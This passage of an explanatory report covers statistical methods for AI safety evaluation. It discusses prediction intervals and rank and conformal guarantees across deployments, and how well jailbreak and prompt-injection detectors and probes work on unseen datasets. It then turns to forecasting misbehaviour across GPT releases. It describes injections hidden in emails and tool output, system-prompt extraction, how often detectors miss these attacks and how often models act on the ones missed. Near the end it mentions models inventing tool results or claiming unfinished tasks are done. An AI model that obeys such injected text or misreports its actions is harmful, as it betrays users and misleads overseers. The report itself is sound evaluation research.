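Here $\hat\mu$ is the pooled average, $\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)$ its standard error and $\hat\tau$ the estimated standard deviation of true values between groups. The formula goes back to *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the use of $K-2$ degrees of freedom an ad hoc allowance for not knowing $\tau$ exactly. In the example, this allowance would raise the upper limit only from 34.0 to 34.5. The assumption that true values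 follow a normal distribution matters more, because twelve deployments are too few to check it.

A reanalysis of seven trials of 10 mg of vortioxetine, a drug for depression, shows how much the choice of interval can matter (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*). On a 60-point scale, patients on the drug improved by an average of 3.57 points more than patients on a placebo, with a confidence interval of 2.17 to 4.97. The widest of several prediction intervals ran from a benefit of 8.1 points to a harm of 0.94. The drug clearly works on average across these trials, but it might do nothing in the next similar group of patients.

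The "95%" in a prediction interval is also an average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Mátrai and colleagues simulated such repetitions with five studies that differed a lot. For the one method that averaged 95%, the interval contained more than 99% of the true values in about 60% of repetitions, but only 20% to 60% of them in a few others. Individual intervals reliably contained close to 95% of the true values only with about 100 studies. The company therefore can't claim that 95% of its future deployments will have rates between 2.4 and 34.

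As a rough check, we can leave out each deployment in turn and compute a prediction interval from the other eleven. The interval contains the left-out rate in eleven cases out of twelve, which is consistent with 95% coverage. It misses only the deployment a safety team would most want to foresee, which had a rate of 30 against a predicted range of 2.8 to 23.6.

### A bound from ranks alone

An analyst who doesn't trust the bell curve can use ranks instead. If thirteen deployments are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the worst. The new one is therefore worse than all twelve old ones with a probability of at most 1 in 13. In general,

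$$P\big(r_{K+1} \le \max(r_1, \dots, r_K)\big) \ge \frac{K}{K+1}.$$

The company's thirteenth rate has at least a 12/13 (92%) chance of being no higher than 30, and at least an 11/13 (85%) chance of being no higher than 18, the second-worst rate so far. A guarantee of 95% needs 19 deployments, because 19/20 is 95%, and one of 99% needs 99. Shukla and colleagues had only three studies to learn from in each round, so a rank argument could have given them a guarantee of at most 75%.

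The bound doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. It also works for noisy measurements, as long as the company tests the new deployment in the same way and with the same number of replies, but it then applies to the measured rate instead of the true one.

The guarantee requires a fixed model. If the company adjusts the model until the rate of 30 falls to 10, the worst rate among the twelve deployments becomes 18. But the company hasn't tuned the model for the thirteenth deployment, so that deployment is more likely than before to have the worst rate of all thirteen.

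Lee and colleagues point out that guarantees of this type hold only on average over the draw of the data. For example, if deployments are independent draws from a large population, the chance that all $K$ of them fall in the mildest share $q$ of that population is $q^K$. For twelve deployments and $q = 0.9$, this is $0.9^{12}$, or 28%. So for more than a quarter of companies in this position, over a tenth of future deployments would exceed the worst rate so far.

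A company could instead want to be 95% sure that at least 95% of all deployments are no worse than the worst one measured. It would then need to measure $K$ deployments with $0.95^K \le 0.05$, which means at least 59 instead of 19.

### When the analyst refits the model

A detector or forecasting equation changes whenever the analyst fits it to different groups, so the rank argument doesn't apply directly. The easiest solution is to fit the detector on six deployments, measure its error on the other six, and apply the rank bound to those six errors. The probability that the error in a new deployment is no higher than the largest of the six is then at least 6/7, or 86%. The guarantee is valid, but the analyst has fitted the detector on only half the deployments.

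Andrews and colleagues use the data more fully. From $n$ groups, they choose $r$ for fitting and test the result on one of the others. They repeat this for every possible choice of fitting groups and test group, pool all the errors and find the value below which a share $\tau$ of them lie. Their Proposition 1 states that the error in a new group is at or below that value with a probability of at least

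$$\tau\left(\frac{n-r}{n+1}\right).$$

The factor comes from counting tests. If the new group had been available from the start, there would be $n+1$ groups in all, and each test would use $r+1$ of them, $r$ for fitting and one for testing. The analyst has seen only the tests that don't involve the new group, which make up a share $(n-r)/(n+1)$ of the total. The errors in a share $\tau$ of these tests lie below the chosen value. In the worst case, the errors in all the other tests, seen and unseen, lie above it.

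With twelve groups, and with the highest pooled error as the limit ($\tau = 1$), the guarantee depends on $r$ as follows.

| Groups used for fitting | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| 0 (a fixed model) | 92% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 6 | 46% |
| 11 (leave one group out) | 8% |

For leave-one-group-out validation, the factor is only $1/(n+1)$. With thirteen groups, including the new one, every test involves twelve, and only one of the thirteen possible sets of twelve leaves out the new group. The resulting guarantee of about 8% is useless, and it gets weaker as the number of groups increases.

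Leave-one-group-out results may still be good forecasts. Andrews and colleagues also derive an upper limit for the same probability, and it is practically 100% when eleven of twelve groups are used for fitting. The proposition therefore barely constrains the probability in this case. It has to cover fitting methods so unstable that one additional group completely changes the result, and most methods are more stable than that.

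In their lottery study, Andrews and colleagues fitted each model on one of 44 groups. With $\tau = 0.95$, the probability of staying below the upper limit is at least $0.95 \times 43/45$, or 91%. For a range with both a lower and an upper limit, it is at least 81%. A company that normally fits its detector on all its customers would get a stronger guarantee this way, but the guarantee would apply to a detector fitted on a single customer, which the company doesn't intend to use.

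### A guarantee that survives leaving one group out

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduces the multi-environment jackknife-minmax, a method that leaves out one group at a time and still has a useful guarantee. "Jackknife" is an old name for leaving out one piece of data at a time, and "minmax" refers to the method's last step. The method predicts a number for each case and puts an interval around it. The analyst chooses two tolerances: $\alpha$, the share of cases in a group whose true values may fall outside their intervals, and $\delta$, the acceptable probability that a new group exceeds that share.

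1. Leave out group $i$ and fit a model $\hat f_{-i}$ on all the others. Do this for each of the $m$ groups.
2. For every case in the left-out group, record the absolute difference between the prediction of $\hat f_{-i}$ and the true value.
3. For each group, find the margin $S_i$ that is large enough to cover a share $1-\alpha$ of these errors, with a small correction for the number of cases.
4. Sort the $m$ margins from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil(1-\delta)(m+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$.
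5. For a new case, compute the predictions of all $m$ models. The interval runs from the lowest prediction minus $q$ to the highest prediction plus $q$.

With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the intervals cover at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the cases in the new group.

The guarantee holds because the model $\hat f_{-i}$ was trained on neither group $i$ nor the new group, so its errors on the two can be compared fairly. If the intervals fail in the new group, the model errors there must be larger than those in nearly every old group in these comparisons. By symmetry, at most a share $\delta$ of the groups can be in that position. Taking the lowest and highest predictions makes the interval wide enough whichever of the $m$ models the comparison uses. In experiments by Duchi and colleagues, a version without this step fell short of the target coverage.

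As a small example, suppose the "model" predicts each of the twelve deployments' rates as the average of the other eleven. Because each deployment has just one rate, its margin is the error of that forecast. The largest error is 21.0, for the deployment with a rate of 30 and a forecast of 9.0. The next largest is 7.9, for the deployment with a rate of 18. The twelve forecasts range from 9.0 to 11.4.

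| Guaranteed probability | Margin $q$ | Interval for the thirteenth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12/13 (92%) | 21.0 | 0 to 32.4 |
| 11/13 (85%) | 7.9 | 1.1 to 19.3 |
| 95% | None available | No upper limit |

At 92%, the upper limit is 32.4, compared with 30 from ranks alone, so refitting raises the limit slightly. At 95%, the fourth step requires the thirteenth of twelve margins, which doesn't exist. This level needs at least 19 groups, as it does with the rank bound. The large difference between the 92% and 85% limits is due to one deployment. Duchi and colleagues note that when $\delta$ is small, a single unusual group can determine the width of the interval for every group.

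They tested the method on 15 electrodes that measure dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, with about 20,000 measurements from each. In each of 100 runs, they fitted it on five electrodes and tested it on the other ten. The intervals met the guarantee. But when they required adequate coverage in more than about two-thirds of new electrodes, the interval became the whole possible range, from 0 to 2,000, because five electrodes were too few, even with about 100,000 measurements in total.

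Duchi and colleagues also tested a version that divides the groups once, fitting the model on some and calculating margins on the rest. Leaving out one group at a time gave narrower intervals with data from five electrodes, but the single division did better with photographs from 50 wildlife cameras. Leaving out one group at a time therefore seems most useful when there are few groups, as is usually the case in AI safety.

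Both versions improve if the analyst has some labelled cases from the new group. Duchi and colleagues use them to estimate whether the group is unusually hard to predict, and widen or narrow its interval to match. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem that a new group with 20 observations isn't exchangeable with old groups that have thousands. Its method picks one old group at random, treats the new group as if it would eventually grow to the same size, and removes the old group from the calibration data. It then uses about half of the new group's early observations to adjust the predictions and adds the rest to the calibration data.

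Mallick and colleagues' guarantee covers the next single observation, not the whole group. They also assume that a group's size is unrelated to its behaviour. This assumption would be false if the company's largest customers ran automated jobs on which the model fails more often.

Early results from a new customer help most with common outcomes. At a failure rate of 9 per 10,000, the first 50 replies have only a 4% chance of including a failure.

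### If new deployments come from a different population

Exchangeability rarely holds exactly, so it is useful to know how fast the guarantees weaken when it doesn't. Andrews and colleagues assume that the observed groups come from one population and the new group from another. They also assume that each kind of group is at least $1/\Gamma$ times and at most $\Gamma$ times as common in the new population as in the old one. If $\Gamma = 1$, the populations are the same. If $\Gamma = 2$, a type of customer that made up 10% of past deployments could make up anything from 5% to 20% of future ones.

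For a model fitted on $r$ of $n$ groups, the guaranteed probability falls to $\tau(n-r)/(n+\Gamma^2)$. For a fixed model and the worst rate of $K$ groups, this becomes

$$\frac{K}{K+\Gamma^2}.$$

The square arises because, in the worst case, the kind of deployment with the highest failure rate becomes $\Gamma$ times as common while the other kinds become $\Gamma$ times as rare. The odds that the new deployment is the worst one then rise from 1 in $K$ to $\Gamma^2$ in $K$.

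| Deployments measured | $\Gamma = 1$ | $\Gamma = 2$ | $\Gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 56% | 36% |
| 12 | 92% | 75% | 57% |
| 19 | 95% | 83% | 68% |
| 76 | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| 171 | 99% | 98% | 95% |

For the company with twelve deployments, the probability that the thirteenth has a rate of 30 or less could be as low as 75% if $\Gamma$ is 2 and 57% if it is 3. A 95% guarantee requires $19\Gamma^2$ deployments, which is 76 if $\Gamma$ is 2 and 171 if it is 3.

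The twelve failure rates contain no information about $\Gamma$, so the company has to get it from another source, such as its sales forecasts. If banks are 10% of its past customers and 30% of its likely new ones, $\Gamma$ is at least 3. It may be higher, because the limit must also hold for narrower types, such as banks that let the model send payments. If the next customer is a hospital and the company has never had one before, no finite $\Gamma$ is large enough. There may also be no limit when users change their behaviour in response to the model.

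A comparison between two systems can still hold after a shift that would make a forecast for either one unreliable. Andrews and colleagues calculated the worst-case upper limit on error for prospect theory and for the random forest in their lottery study. Prospect theory's limit was lower or equal for every value of $\Gamma$, at the median and at all higher quantiles. Similarly, an AI company might be able to show that one detector is the safer choice for new customers even if it can't predict how many attacks that detector will miss.

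### Groups, prompts and replies

Adding prompts can't make up for having too few groups, just as adding patients couldn't make up for having too few centres in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues. But each group still needs enough prompts, and rarer failures require more.

The earlier calculation for 520 clean prompts also gives this number. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the true rate is $p$, a test needs

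$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Kaur gives the resulting numbers for four failure rates.

| True failure rate | Prompts needed to see at least one failure with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so even zero failures on any of them can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Comparing failure rates between two groups takes more prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a test needs about 3,679 prompts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. If both rates are ten times lower, it needs about ten times as many.

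These requirements apply to each deployment. Suppose the company had tested each of its twelve deployments with 500 prompts instead of a million replies. It would expect six or seven failures across all 6,000 prompts. The worst deployment, with a true rate of 30 per 10,000, would have a 22% chance of showing no failures, and the company could easily have mistaken it for one of the best.

More replies from the same deployments eventually add little. On the log scale, the variance due to chance in a failure count of $c$ is roughly $1/c$, and the variance between the twelve deployments is $0.574^2$, or 0.33. Chance therefore contributes about as much variance as the real differences do when each deployment has three failures, and about a tenth as much when each has 30. At a typical rate of 9 failures per 10,000 replies, reaching 30 failures takes about 33,000 replies per deployment.

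A company that can grade 1.2 million replies could take 100,000 from each of 12 deployments or 30,000 from each of 40. Using 40 deployments makes each measured rate less precise, but it raises the rank guarantee from 92% to 98% and cuts the standard error of the average log rate by more than 40%.

The number of replies to each prompt is a separate choice. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which two small models answered 5,694 safety prompts five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. For one model, the share of unsafe replies was 7.5% in both runs, but the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. For the other, the share stayed at 0.63%, while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

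A company that counts failing prompts must therefore sample the same number of replies per prompt in every deployment. Otherwise, the deployment it tests most thoroughly will look the most dangerous. Counting failing replies avoids this problem, but developers don't always publish that count. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per reply, which is the rate users would experience.

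## Attack and misuse detectors tested on datasets they never saw

Detectors suit leave-one-dataset-out validation because an analyst can refit a small classifier for each held-out dataset in minutes. Fomin did this with 18 public datasets containing 105,034 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct requests for harmful content, role-play jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or the output of software tools. The harmless prompts are mostly office emails and ordinary requests for help. Fomin merged one dataset of only 114 prompts with another that it closely resembled, which left 17 datasets to hold out in turn.

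The detectors are linear probes. When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B each list has 4,096 numbers. Fomin took the last layer's activations $h$ at the end of the user's message and fitted one weight for each number:

$$P(\text{attack}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

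Each round refits only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, while the language model stays the same.

| Language model | AUC, five-fold cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With an AUC of 0.996, a random attack gets a lower score than a random harmless prompt in about four of every 1,000 pairs. With an AUC of 0.912, this happens in about 88 pairs. Fomin puts the gap at 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across the four models, although the two AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The official test sets included with some of the datasets did not reveal this gap either, giving an AUC of 0.997 on Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin chose the layer for some models by its held-out accuracy, which may make the right-hand column slightly too high.

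Results on individual datasets vary far more than these averages suggest. The next table gives the Llama-3.1-8B probe's accuracy on some of these datasets at a threshold of 0.5.

| Held-out dataset | Content | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 99.6% |
| InjecAgent | Attacks hidden in tool output | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 82.6% |
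| LLMail | Attacks hidden in emails | 71.4% |
| BIPIA | Mostly attacks hidden in emails, code and tables | 63.1% |
| HarmBench | Direct harmful requests | 42.8% |

AdvBench and HarmBench contain the same general kind of attack, but the probe caught more than nine in ten attacks in one and fewer than half in the other. The similarity between the datasets raised even these figures. When Fomin held out both at once, accuracy on the pair fell by another 26.5 points.

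A good result on one language model is also weak evidence of how well a probe will work on another. The 98.9% detection rate for InjecAgent fell to 0% on Qwen-3.5-2B. On the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it was 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at another.

Fomin computed the overall AUC by pooling the scores from all 17 rounds, because an AUC requires both attacks and harmless text and 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one or the other. The pooled figure therefore compares attacks scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If one round's probe gives higher scores to everything, the pooled AUC can fall even though each probe ranks its own prompts well. The AUCs for the six datasets with both kinds of text range from 0.655 to 0.994.

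### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin's proposed explanation is that the probes learn which dataset a prompt comes from. To check whether the activations contain this information, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time, against a baseline of 5.6%. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features. Here the list had 131,072 features, with about 47 active at a time. Researchers use these features because each one ideally represents a single recognisable concept.

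This shows that a probe could exploit the dataset's identity, but not that it does. Fomin therefore looked at how much the attack detector's weights depend on single datasets. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ when the detector trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$. The coefficient retention of the feature is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature might have a weight of 2.0 in the full detector, 1.9 without the Enron emails and 0.2 without LLMail. Its retention is at most 0.1, because most of its apparent value came from LLMail. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

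A feature that correctly identifies attacks can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains attacks in tool output, a feature that identifies them will lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out. A feature that responds to the dataset's formatting can lose weight in the same way, so low retention alone doesn't show which kind of feature it is.

Removing the 14 flagged features lowered the average held-out AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

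Seven standard remedies also failed to close it. Fomin tried six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in held-out result (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise the detector for using information that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | –1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | –1.0 |
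| The same, with the square root of size | –0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | –0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to –0.1 |
| Set the 22 flagged features to zero | +0.7 |

The second remedy is the most informative. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing (–0.02 points on average), so the directions that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks. The remedy's effect varied widely between datasets. The result for LLMail improved by 21.4 points, while the one for InjecAgent fell by 34.4. The overlap makes sense for InjecAgent, which is recognisable partly because its attacks sit in tool output, and a detector needs that information.

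### Is the gap an artefact of one-sided datasets?

So many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text that a critic could reasonably attribute the gap Fomin measured to a defect in the collection, and expect a better collection to show no gap. Most of the shortcut features on Llama do come from such datasets.

Fomin replies with results for mixed datasets only. On five of them, which contain between 30% and 91% attacks, the detector's accuracy fell by a weighted average of 12.5 points (range 3.4 to 22.2) when it had not been trained on the dataset. One-sided test data therefore can't be the whole explanation. The fall in accuracy isn't directly comparable with the same model's 8.4-point fall in AUC.

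The detectors in this check could still have learned shortcuts if they trained on one-sided datasets. Fomin does not state whether they did, but probably trained new probes on mixed datasets alone, which would make the reply stronger. Adding BIPIA, which is 95% attacks, raises the gap to 41.1 points. The probe in the main experiment was about 74% accurate on these six datasets, so its gap could have been at most about 26 points.

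A detector can also pass a held-out test because only the attacks were held out, not the harmless prompts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four families of attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. Its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false positives. But the harmless prompts were split at random, so a detector could do just as well by flagging everything except familiar harmless formats. The result is therefore not a clear counterexample to Fomin, whose design avoids this problem by holding out harmless datasets too.

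In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on four jailbreak sources and tested them on five others. The test set had the reverse imbalance, with only 100 harmless prompts out of 3,296, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.985. The share of attacks caught is more useful than F1 here.

| Detector | Attacks caught, random split | Attacks caught, unseen sources |
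|---|---|---|
| Random forest on word frequencies | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) on word frequencies | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3, a small language model | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, a larger one | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Mamba-130M, a small model of another design | 95.6% | 97.5% |

Detectors that use word frequencies lose the most, since they have no information about words absent from training. Language models lose less, presumably because they learned in pretraining that different words can mean similar things. Mamba appears to lose nothing, but Majhi and colleagues seem to have used a single trained version of it in all their tests, and the random-split training data includes prompts from the five "unseen" sources. Including those prompts makes a large difference, as Gemma's F1 score on the five sources rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when it trained on the random-split data.

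Choosing a detector based on its results on one held-out dataset is also risky. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) kept three test datasets out of all training, design and threshold decisions, and found that the best detector changed from one dataset to another. Fine-tuned language models did best overall, but a simple word-frequency model was competitive on a dataset whose harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks.

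### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini, its main language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed these probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They decided in advance which kinds of data to leave out of training, based on the changes they expected in real use, rather than leaving out each dataset in turn.

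The training data contained short prompts and conversations with several turns, some of them attacks and others harmless. Some of the harmless ones resembled attacks, such as a question about how a past security breach happened. Four kinds of data appeared only in the final test:

- long harmless prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens
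- long attacks, made by adding code to harmful requests in the same way
- attacks that use known jailbreaks
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories

Earlier probes failed on long prompts because of how they combine token scores. The simplest probe averages them. Suppose each attack token scores +10, every other token scores –1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above zero. A 50-token attack in a 100-token prompt gives an average of 4.5. The same attack in a 900,000-token prompt gives –0.999, almost the same as the –1 that harmless code would get.

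Taking the highest token score instead solves this problem, but the probe then flags far too many harmless prompts, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will probably get high scores by chance. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues averaged the scores within windows of ten tokens and took the highest average. An isolated high score has less effect on such an average, but a short attack can still dominate it.

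| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight each token gets | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with the highest token score in place of the average | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary attention probe, with long prompts in its training data | 1.3% | 1.2% |
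| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Either a better design or more varied training data therefore recovered most of the performance lost on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because their activations don't fit in the memory of Google's chips. The windowed probe did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts.

Neither remedy worked for every kind of data. The windowed probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 70.5% for the simple linear probe. But it missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and diverse training data.

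A single weighted error summarises each detector, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic much more heavily than missed attacks. This weighting suits a product with very few attackers among its users. The windowed probe's weighted error is 2.64%, from which a reader could not infer the 42.5%.

The long-prompt figures are also somewhat less independent than those from a true held-out test, because Kramár and colleagues set out to solve the long-prompt problem and picked the windowed probe for further work after comparing test errors. They did choose its threshold on separate data, which contained only short prompts.

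### Thresholds that do not carry over

A good AUC doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen on some datasets will work on another. In Fomin's study, the best threshold varied across held-out datasets from 0.01 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond AUROC* for several detectors on four language models. They set each detector's threshold in the usual way, to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions, and then applied it to real messages from chatbot users. The table shows the results for a linear probe, with the share of attacks caught averaged over 12 types of jailbreak.

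| Language model | Harmless user messages flagged (target 5%) | Attacks caught | Attacks caught after resetting the threshold on user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The high detection rates in the third column depended on flagging two to four times as many harmless messages as planned. With only 200 prompts for setting the threshold, chance alone could raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 9%, but not to these levels. Part of the reason is that the probe's training data also included Dolly prompts. The probe gives familiar prompts low scores, so a threshold based on them is too low for other prompts. This can't be the only cause, because detectors that had not trained on Dolly mostly exceeded the target too.

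The same study shows that a detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a given threshold. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama-2, it had an AUC of 0.942 for a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. It caught only 11.4% of these attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless messages, but all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. The other 88.6% of attacks scored in the narrow band between the two thresholds, so they still ranked above more than 92% of harmless messages, which is enough for a high AUC.

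*Confidently Wrong* helps to distinguish a badly set threshold from a detector's inability to tell attacks from harmless documents, which needs a different fix. It set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on short, direct prompts, then tested the detector on documents with a hidden instruction, such as one to answer in emoji. A language model acting as judge missed 80.5% of these attacks. But its AUC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks with an acceptable rate of false positives.

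ProtectAI-v2, a widely available detector, had an AUC of 0.424 on the same task, which is worse than random scoring. It missed 69.3% of the attacks and flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents. With its threshold reset to flag only 1% of the harmless documents, it missed 99.3% of the attacks. No threshold can fix this, so the detector needs different training data or a different design.

An overall calibration score can hide both problems when attacks are rare. In one of these tests, 60 of 838 documents contained an attack, so a detector that gave every document a score of 0% would have a calibration error of 60/838, or 7%. Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta, had an error of 6.2% in that test, even though its scores for attacks were on average about 91 points below the correct score of 100%. That gap alone does not prove bad calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated detector gives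 some attacks low scores. But a company that looked only at the 6.2% would not know how the detector scores attacks.

Low scores on missed attacks also weaken a common safeguard, in which a detector that uses little compute passes uncertain cases to one that uses more. In the system Majhi and colleagues built, the first detector was confidently wrong about 72% of the attacks from unseen sources, so it never passed them on. Adding the second detector raised the F1 score from 0.435 to only 0.573, even though the second detector scored 0.981 when it checked every prompt.

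Goehausen and Sousa propose a routine check. They choose one threshold for all 16 of their benchmark datasets, then find the threshold each dataset would need for the same false positive rate, and report the spread. A wide spread suggests that the common threshold won't suit every deployment. A stricter version would choose the common threshold on 15 datasets, measure the false positive rate on the remaining one, and repeat this until each dataset has been held out once.

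When a held-out test exposes a weakness, developers can add examples of the missed attack, but this can make the detector worse at catching other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's reference prompts with examples of character-string attacks. On Llama-3, the share of these attacks that MTK caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average for the other 11 types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of character-string attacks from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other types fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who adds data for one weakness therefore has to repeat the held-out tests for all the other attacks.

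### From a missed attack to a harmful reply

These studies measure how well detectors recognise malicious prompts from new sources, mostly public datasets. Fomin notes that the gap in performance between familiar and new sources depends on which datasets the analyst picks.

The detection rates above measure how well detectors classify prompts, not how often the language model fails. A model may refuse a malicious prompt that the detector missed, or try to comply and produce nothing useful. Even a probe that reads the model's own activations predicts only the prompt's label, which can be only loosely related to whether the model gives harmful help. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, only three met their stricter standard of giving someone usable help.

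For an attack to succeed, the detector has to miss it and the model has to act on it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{missed}) \times P(\text{model acts on it} \mid \text{missed}).$$

*Confidently Wrong* measured both parts for hidden instructions in documents. The detector ProtectAI-v2 missed 68% of them. The seven-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 followed 38% of those it missed, so 26% of all attacks succeeded. The three-billion-parameter version followed 43% of the same missed attacks, which raised the success rate to 29%.

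## Forecasting misbehaviour rates across successive model releases

Whether a missed attack succeeds depends on the model behind the detector, and AI companies replace their models every few months. A new model may refuse requests the old one granted, or misbehave in ways the old one never did. Williams and colleagues tested whether OpenAI could forecast these changes by replaying past conversations with the new model, a method called deployment simulation.

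### How the forecast works

Suppose a company is about to replace model $Y$ with model $X$.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with $Y$. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have $X$ write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the company's list, and add any that turn up.
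4. Fix the instructions that an AI grader will use for each kind of misbehaviour, apply them to the new replies, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with $X$ and compare.

For example, a user might exchange four messages with GPT-5.2 about a household budget and then ask for a total. The simulation keeps the whole exchange, including GPT-5.2's replies, and GPT-5.4 writes only the final answer. If the grader marks 25 of 100,000 such answers as hateful, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is 25 per 100,000.

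Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of some misbehaviour when $X$ answers conversations taken from $Y$, and $r(X)$ the real rate after $X$ is released. The forecast assumes the two rates are about equal. Because $X$ writes only one reply, the simulation can't show how the conversation would have continued. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

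Forecasting across releases is forward validation with each release as a group. The forecast for GPT-5.4 uses conversations with GPT-5.2 and none with GPT-5.4. But each release changes both the model and the time period. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January, and the GPT-5.4 ones from March. If hateful replies become more common, the cause could be the new model or what people ask in March.

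Simulation can partly separate the effect of the model from the effect of the traffic. The company can estimate the model's effect by giving both models the same old conversations. It can estimate the effect of the traffic only after release, by giving the same model old and new conversations.

### Four releases and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study covers "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer.

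| Release | ChatGPT conversations | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 200,000 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | about 200,000 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 200,000 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 700,000 | 12 to 26 March 2026 |

Four releases allow three forecasts, because GPT-5 has no predecessor in the data. The team made the GPT-5.4 forecast without knowing the outcome and the other two in retrospect.

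Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour are disallowed content, such as hate, harassment and help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. One of these is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

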